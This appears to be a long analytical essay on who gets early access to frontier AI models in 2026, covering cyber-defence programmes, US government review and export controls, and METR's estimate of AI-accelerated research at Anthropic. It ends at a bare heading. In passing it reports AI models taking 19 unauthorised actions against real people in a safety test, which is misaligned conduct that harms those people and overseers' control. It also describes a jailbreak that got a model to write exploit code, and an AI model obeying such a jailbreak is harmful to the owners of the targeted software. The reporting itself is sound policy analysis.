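OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers Daybreak has had since August. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from a general-purpose model, but the model still refuses the most dangerous requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. When OpenAI tested requests for advanced attack techniques, the ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, the same model under Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.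 Yet GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. Red members get a model that is somewhat better at attack techniques, but the difference in what it refuses is much larger.

OpenAI also used Daybreak for the first release of GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model. SiliconANGLE reported that only a limited number of Daybreak customers could use Astra at its September launch, with wider availability to follow within days. By November Astra was an established commercial product, and Goel called it Fable's primary competitor and compared their prices in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*.

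Google started more cautiously, reserving the cybersecurity version of its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, announced in July, for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither a price nor its criteria for granting access. The Fairwind programme followed on 2 September. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), Google vice president Flynn wrote that it had more than 650 partners and that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and the main technology platforms would have priority. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds that Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners must track which employees use the model, and may not share or resell access.

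Gemini 4 Argon went to a set of Fairwind defenders on 30 September and to a much larger group on 13 October. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode For Pro & Ultra* reports that this larger group included subscribers to Google's Pro plan, which the first announcement had not mentioned. Pro costs $20 a month in the US, while the Ultra plan costs at least $100. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Vetted defenders kept an advantage. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that they get a version with specialised security capabilities and that Google planned to admit hundreds more partners.

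The exclusive period was therefore about nine weeks for Mythos, 13 days for Argon and, if OpenAI kept to its plan, only days for Astra. Thirteen days is very little time to repair software. Argon's more lasting restriction is on its specialised version.

### The defenders' head start

The main argument for selective access is that the people who maintain software should get a model before attackers do. A model that can find a flaw for maintainers can also find it for an attacker. The attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while the maintainers have to confirm the report, write and test a patch, and get everyone to install it. If both receive the model on the same day, the attack may come before the repair.

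In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some could release them without safeguards against misuse. On this view, holding Mythos back gives defenders limited time, which they should use to prepare.

Simon Willison, a software developer who had no access to the model, independently supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but expected that the caution was warranted. He quoted a test in which Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The earlier Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

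Willison also checked an Anthropic researcher's claim that the model had found a 27-year-old bug that let anyone crash a server running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found a matching fix dated 25 March, two weeks before the announcement, in code that was about 27 years old.

The totals are harder to interpret. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many had been fixed, but said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. OpenAI's August figures also lack a total for repairs. Its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, and were still working with partners to disclose and fix them. OpenAI reported one completed repair, to a serious flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

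Defenders gain nothing from finding a flaw until they fix it. The head start protects people only to the extent that patches reach their machines before attackers get equivalent models, and the published totals don't measure how often that happens.

Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Anthropic's models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. He also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1. Repeated scanning seems to make the software safer, but a stronger model then finds bugs the last one missed. Defenders could therefore ask for early access to every new release, and a temporary exception could become the normal way to launch a model.

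The argument also doesn't justify everything Anthropic did in April. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was dangerous mainly because of its security skills. Partners used it for defence, but this included checking software before release, and Anthropic also suggested using it to rebuild old programs in safer languages. Both uses are close to ordinary software development, where the partners have competitors who couldn't use the model. Fable removed much of the partners' advantage in June, once Anthropic could restrict the dangerous uses separately.

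### Who was left out

The most obvious objection is that some of the world's largest companies got access first. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when news of Mythos leaked in March, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several competitors fell by between 5% and 11% because investors feared that AI would reduce demand for security products. About two weeks later, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners. Smaller security firms faced the same threat but did not get the same access.

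Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation maintain software that billions of people use, so a single repair can protect users who have never heard of Glasswing. Giving the model first to a thousand small businesses would have protected far fewer people. But the launch partners had no reason to scan software that a hospital had commissioned for itself or bought from a small supplier.

Most countries also had no organisation among the 150 that joined in June. Anthropic said it intended to extend access much further, but its rules make that difficult in some places. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. A water company that meets every technical requirement could still be refused because its government might demand access.

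AI companies decide who gets their strongest models, and Xataka objects that no outsider can audit their criteria. Anthropic has since partly answered this objection by publishing what evidence it wants from applicants and the general reasons it may refuse them. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

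Refusals affect defenders outside the programmes too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Safeguards that slow attackers also slow a small company's only security engineer, at least until her application for access is approved.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have a different problem, which is finding time to review security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said in April that he was spending hours a day on them, and that many were really good. In August, Anthropic created a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help such projects. The credits pay for more use of Claude, which can write patches but can also produce more reports for volunteers to read. OpenAI's Patch the Planet looks better suited to the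 problem, because engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings, remove duplicates and write patches before the maintainers see them. More than 30 projects, including curl, had agreed to take part when TestingCatalog described it.

Flynn reports that Google has put $36 million into 35 US cyber clinics, which give free security support to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. This support does not necessarily include a better model.

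The later expansion is the best answer to the charge of elitism. In April, Anthropic alone decided who got access, and it chose about 50 organisations. Since October, anyone on a paid plan has been able to apply for Defense Access if they can prove their identity, do security work and meet the basic security rules. Anthropic promises a decision within days. The group is still restricted and far smaller than Anthropic thinks necessary. In June, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

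### Early testing by customers, investors and commentators

Developers give some early access for safety reasons, but they also let selected customers try a model before its launch to learn whether it is useful and, often, to collect praise for the announcement. In the publicity for Fable 5.2, Tom Pritchard, an engineer at the online-shopping company Shopify, says the model feels like working with another senior engineer, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. OpenAI gave early access to the security firm SpecterOps, whose chief technology officer said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do a job that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks.

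Customers with early access get extra practice with the new model and can plan around it. The developer gets feedback and decides whose opinion the public reads first, and its announcement is unlikely to include testers who found the model disappointing.

When an investor gets early access, it can be hard to tell whether the reason is favour or need. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and both got Mythos Preview in April. Their software is important enough to justify early access on security grounds alone. A venture fund with no critical systems to defend would not have that justification. An early trial would mainly let it judge the next product before other investors had seen it.

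Commentators have less to gain financially, but a writer who has already tested a model can publish a detailed review on launch day, when interest is highest. That writer also depends on the company for the next invitation, which is a reason to review the model kindly. Well-placed writers don't always get early access, though. Willison counted himself among those who were "not trusted partners", and on the day of Argon's wider release, Search Engine Journal's reporter was still waiting for it to appear on a personal Pro account.

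### Paying for volume and speed

Once a model is on general sale, how much a person can use it depends on how much they pay. When Fable 5 launched, subscribers could use it without buying extra credits only until 22 June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Goel reports that with Fable 5.2, subscribers to the basic Pro plan can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable. Anthropic also reset customers' usage limits one to three times during launch week, depending on how long they had subscribed.

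Customers can also pay for speed. Fable 5.2's fast mode produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, which would raise the cost of the earlier example from $1,200 to $2,400. The answers are no better, but someone working to a deadline can try more ideas in the time available. To use Mythos, a customer needs Anthropic's approval as well as the money.

Heavy use can change what a person can attempt. In one demonstration, an Anthropic engineer had more than 1,000 Fable agents (copies of the model working on their own) write and test a prototype operating system over eight days. A Pro subscriber has the same model but could hardly repeat that on half a weekly allowance, while in principle any company with the money could.

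Access through paid tiers depends mostly on wealth. Once Google had opened Argon to Pro subscribers, an ordinary user in the US could get it for $20 a month. That is a small sum for a law firm, but not for everyone who relies on the free version. Developers can also give free usage to people they choose. Business Today's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Argon globally; Here’s what you should know* reports that Google offered 10,000 scientists six months of free use at the highest level of Antigravity, its software-development platform.

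### OpenAI's decision on Cursor

A developer can also refuse a customer because of who owns it. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. SpaceX had just completed its purchase of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, for a price of $60 billion according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

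OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) presents the decision as a question of trust. It says that Elon Musk's companies have a record of breaking contracts, that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, and that a model as capable as Astra requires more accountability. OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's service on 12 November, the longest notice its contract allowed. Until then Cursor could keep the models it had but would get no new ones, so its customers would have no access to Astra even during the notice period.

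OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, argues that the withdrawal turns model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthens Codex. It also notes that programmers can still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor if they have their own OpenAI accounts.

That exception makes it unlikely that OpenAI was worried about what Cursor's users might do with its models. It fits with distrust of SpaceX, because OpenAI would deal with each programmer directly. It fits equally well with commercial rivalry, because Cursor can no longer offer OpenAI's models as part of its own service. OpenAI may well have had both motives.

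Developers sometimes give their rivals access. Google, which competes with Anthropic for customers, was a Glasswing launch partner and could use Mythos Preview two months before the public got Fable. Google's software is so widely used that unrepaired flaws in it would have endangered Anthropic's customers too. Cursor had no comparable claim to access, and its new owner was building a competing model.

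## Governments as first users and as gatekeepers

OpenAI and Anthropic can decide who uses their models, but in June 2026 the US government made some of those decisions for them. Anthropic had to switch off two models that customers were already using. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched its next model to about 20 government-approved customers, and everyone else had to wait.

### What a state gains from using, testing or controlling a model

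A government can be among the first to use a frontier model for its own work. Its departments can use it to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool, and its intelligence agencies can look for flaws in other countries' systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions claims that AI models supported the US operation to extract Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela.

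A government that tests a model learns what the model can do and how easily someone can get around its safeguards, usually before customers or legislators find out. The British government's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In July the institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with key safeguards off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The tests gave the British government important information but no say over who could use either model.

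A state can control who uses a model even if no official ever uses it. It can use that control to keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but also to favour its own companies or punish a developer it dislikes. Testing often leads to control, because a bad result is a reason to restrict the model.

### The executive order of 2 June

The Trump administration had been considering reviews of new models since at least the spring. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei for the alarm. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks conceded that there was some truth in it.

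An early draft of Trump's AI executive order would have made reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed made reviews voluntary and limited government access to 30 days.

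The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a review that begins with a classified test of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive government systems and gathers foreign intelligence, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which officials help to choose.

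The government therefore gets the model first, the partners second and the public third. Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can then have the model to themselves.

The order's stated reasons for choosing partners early are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another section directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large companies, so the government would widen access if it did this well. But the order sets no target for how many hospitals or banks should get a model.

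It also leaves open whether officials may put a model to work during the 30 days or only test it. The agencies and developers were to settle the limits on use later. Hurel asks whether the government's access covers only the ability under review or is open-ended. Open-ended access would give the NSA up to a month to do work that no organisation outside the developer could do, while staff who may only test the model would gain information but no help with their other work.

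On paper, a developer can ignore all of this, because the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company can't use the order to challenge its exclusion from the partner list. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that moves like this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was already in such a conflict, as it was suing the Pentagon.

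### The export-control order of 12 June

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration imposed a mandatory restriction on two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export controls can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

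Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had prompted this by finding a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

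In its defence, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, came to a similar view. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that any risk it showed also existed with other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. That claim is sweeping, though a group of technology and security executives did prepare a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic says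 Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which made it hard for outsiders to judge the government's side.

Officials' concerns went beyond a single jailbreak. DW reports that they feared foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit the software flaws that such models find. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says they also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. An order against foreign users is a reasonable response to these concerns, but a poor response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same prompts.

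Anthropic nevertheless addressed the jailbreak by training a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for a list of approved institutions. Semafor counts more than 100 institutions on the list, all in the US, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained unavailable to the public for several more days. At this stage, access depended mainly on whom the government trusted. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

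He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It offered staff to work alongside government testers and significant computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but a dispute over who could use two existing models still ended with the government better placed to see the next ones first.

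In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI went through government review before launching GPT-5.6. It had been previewing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to release it in stages. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 customers. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Altman told employees that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

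The public announcement, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was milder. It described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could simply mean that OpenAI had sent officials a list. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but the preview began two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to take down its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

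OpenAI agreed to the preview as a short-term step but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The preview also covered Terra, the middle of GPT-5.6's three sizes, which OpenAI described as performing about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so it is hard to see what danger the government avoided by keeping Terra from the public, unless Terra was much better at hacking than at other tasks.

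General release followed after about two weeks. The table shows which customers could use each model during the dispute.

| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Glasswing partners | General public | Not yet launched |
| 12–26 June | None | None | Not yet launched |
| 26–30 June | More than 100 approved US institutions | None | About 20 approved customers |
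| Early July | Approved partners | General public | About 20 approved customers |
| From about mid-July | Approved partners | General public | General public |

These delays were short. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for longer in the spring, without any government order. The larger change was that government officials now decided who got access. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June needed their approval, but they had published no criteria and the customer had nowhere to appeal.

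### The review since August

On 4 August the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies through the finished framework for reviews. It did not plan to publish the document and had not done so by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). The White House chose to keep it secret, since Trump's order, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, classifies the test of cyber abilities and the threshold but not the framework.

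Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, preferably in a form close to the one they plan to release. Various officials review it, with no single agency in charge. The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.

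Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the review would briefly reduce their head start over everyone else. But the word could refer to government employees who handle the submitted copy.

Even on Nolan's reading, the effect on staff access would be small. Developers submit models when they are nearly ready for release, and by then their researchers may have used them for months. The order also ties the review to a planned release, so it might never cover a model that a company intends to keep for its own use. The framework therefore does little about internal deployment, where the access gap has been longest.

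The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This spares their developers a delay, and a government can't easily withdraw a model that people may already have downloaded. But Nolan reports that some smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. She also notes that the exclusion covers the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

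People who disagree about much else criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, said a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review frontier models before release, but objects to unpublished thresholds. She notes that for decades US export rules set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. She proposes doing the same for AI by publishing which abilities trigger a review and keeping the detailed tests classified. A developer could aim to stay just below a published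 threshold. But if the threshold is secret, developers can't plan launches, and customers can't tell whether the government is applying the same standard to every company.

A place on the unpublished partner list has commercial value too. Hurel adds that AI developers can benefit from giving the government early access because doing so may help them win its contracts. She thinks this creates a serious risk of capture, since each developer negotiates alone and officials can use the relationship to shape what the developer sells.

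In September, six technology companies signed a separate White House accord on how companies control their own models. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones from that meeting concerns who gets early access.

### Countries that depend on Washington's decisions

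Some foreign organisations, reportedly including NATO, got a Mythos-class model through Project Glasswing's June expansion. But access to the newest version, Mythos 5, depended on the US government. The letter of 12 June cut off foreign users, and the letter of 26 June restored access only to institutions in the US. Semafor reported that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get the model, and that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated by their dependence on Washington. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about extending access to Glasswing's international partners.

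European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in France that month but, according to Hurel, did not discuss the directive.

Britain's AI Security Institute has access to test models, and the European Union has a legal route to the same access. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act allow its AI Office to demand information from developers, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. Hurel contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the US, and adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator. The AI Office's testing powers are of limited use to a European central bank that wants to repair its own software, because they don't give the bank permission to use the model.

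It is unclear whether allies qualify as "trusted partners" under the US framework. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and in October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Trump's order mentions rural hospitals and community banks among those officials should help, but does not mention allies.

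Some countries are trying to depend less on American companies. The European Commission has proposed measures to develop European AI tools and infrastructure. In the UK, a group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Other countries build on open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme does with Alibaba's Qwen. Hurel doubts that such projects can bring full independence. A national model would also have to be nearly as good as Mythos to make up for losing access to it. But a government that has seen the US switch off a model overnight may accept a weaker one that it can run itself. If many do, US restrictions will become less effective and Chinese developers will gain users.

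### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even the US government can't get everything it wants from a developer. Before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it had fallen out with the Pentagon over whether the military could use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, not over whether the military could have them.

The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in the federal courts in late June. By then relations had improved somewhat, and Trump had said after the G7 summit that the company was no longer a threat to national security.

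A developer's refusal can limit what a state does with AI, and would matter most if officials wanted help with something illegal, such as seizing power. But a single developer has limited leverage when the state can buy from someone else. Hurel observes that OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and sought their own deals with the US national security establishment. Anthropic's refusal would have constrained the Pentagon much more if those companies had insisted on the same limits.

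The government also had reason to compromise, because an agency that stops using Claude loses Mythos for its own security work. On 26 June, Lutnick approved government agencies, among other institutions, for Mythos 5, so either Trump's ban had exceptions by then or officials had stopped enforcing part of it.

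## How much better access adds to what people can do

A better model gives people an advantage only if they achieve more with it than with the next best model they could have used. Suppose an analysis takes ten hours by hand, five hours with the best public model and four hours with an unreleased one. An analyst with the unreleased model works 2.5 times as fast as one with no AI, but only 1.25 times as fast as one with the public model. The second figure is her augmentation gain.

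The gain from better access can vary greatly between tasks. Mythos 5.2 did barely better than Fable 5.2 on scientific research tasks, so most scientists would gain little from access to it. But in the Firefox test, Mythos Preview often produced working exploits, while the older Opus 4.6 hardly ever did. When the next best model almost always fails, comparing how fast people work with each model tells us little, because the better model lets them do work they otherwise couldn't. Neither test measured what people achieved with the models.

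### Why most studies measure something else

A typical trial of AI at work gives AI to one group and withholds it from another. This helps an employer decide whether to buy AI, but it doesn't show what a better model would add. Companies often compare their staff's output now with that of several years ago, when the models were weaker and the staff had different habits. Benchmarks compare one model with another, but usually without a person using them.

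Trials that compare two good models are hard to run. A careful trial takes months, and a new model may arrive before it ends. The difference between two good models is also likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants. The biggest obstacle is that the most relevant trial would use an unreleased model, which an outside economist can't do without the developer's permission.

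Even a simple claim about productivity can be hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to trade it for technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

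The same test can define the augmentation gain if the staff give up only the unreleased model and keep the best public one. The analyst in the earlier example would need to work 15 extra minutes per hour to make up for losing that model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on people who use unreleased models comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay for the work but supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse data.

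The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's more cautious overall conclusion, as quoted by thezvi, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that a true figure "closer to 1.3x or 3x" would not be surprising. The team based this wider range on everything it saw, while the confidence interval applies only to the growth in benchmark scores.

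Some of the other calculations gave much lower figures. Bot Mutiny reports that different ways of analysing the data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. If the earlier figures were understated, Anthropic may have sped up less than its own scores suggest.

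The index has other weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in models' general usefulness. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look fast.

Still, the estimate surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Anthropic's published estimates had risen from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

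### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, guessing its share at about 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to between 1.7 and 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on recursive self-improvement, Rodriguez says that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain how long it has lasted.

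The 80% share is much less certain than the change in benchmark scores, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the full report, which was about 100 pages long. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public version leaves out estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

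Bot Mutiny also lists some limits on METR's independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions.

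METR was still willing to contradict its host. It also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, and Anthropic reported in August that its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

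Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that its fully autonomous contributions matter less so far. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon.

The main limitation for premise 2 is that METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with a similar company that had only public models. Such a company would also have had better AI in October 2026 than a year earlier, and might have sped up too, though perhaps by less. The doubling therefore includes some benefits that outsiders also received. It shows that AI can greatly increase what a research organisation achieves, but not how much of the increase depends on privileged access.

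### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the company's models show. Those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

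Dividing one figure by the other gives an augmentation gain of two over Mythos 5. This is the closest published results come to comparing people using an unreleased model with people using a roughly public one, since Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added safeguards. A gain of that size would be a very large advantage for a head start of a few months.

But the figures come from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. Infobae explains that staff put little effort into their answers, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

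Even if the poll answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), a standard formula from computing called Amdahl's law. The remaining work might include waiting for experiments to finish or for someone to decide what to try next. If AI makes about 55% of the work 12 times faster, the whole process becomes twice as fast.

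Suppose an older model speeds up the same 55% only sixfold. The whole process is then 1.85 times as fast as without AI. Switching to the new model doubles the speed of the work that AI can help with but makes the whole process only 9% faster. If the new model can also help with other work, so that p rises to 70%, the process becomes 2.8 times as fast as without AI, about 50% faster than with the older model. The advantage of better access depends heavily on whether the better model can do things that the public one can't.

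### What tests of models leave out

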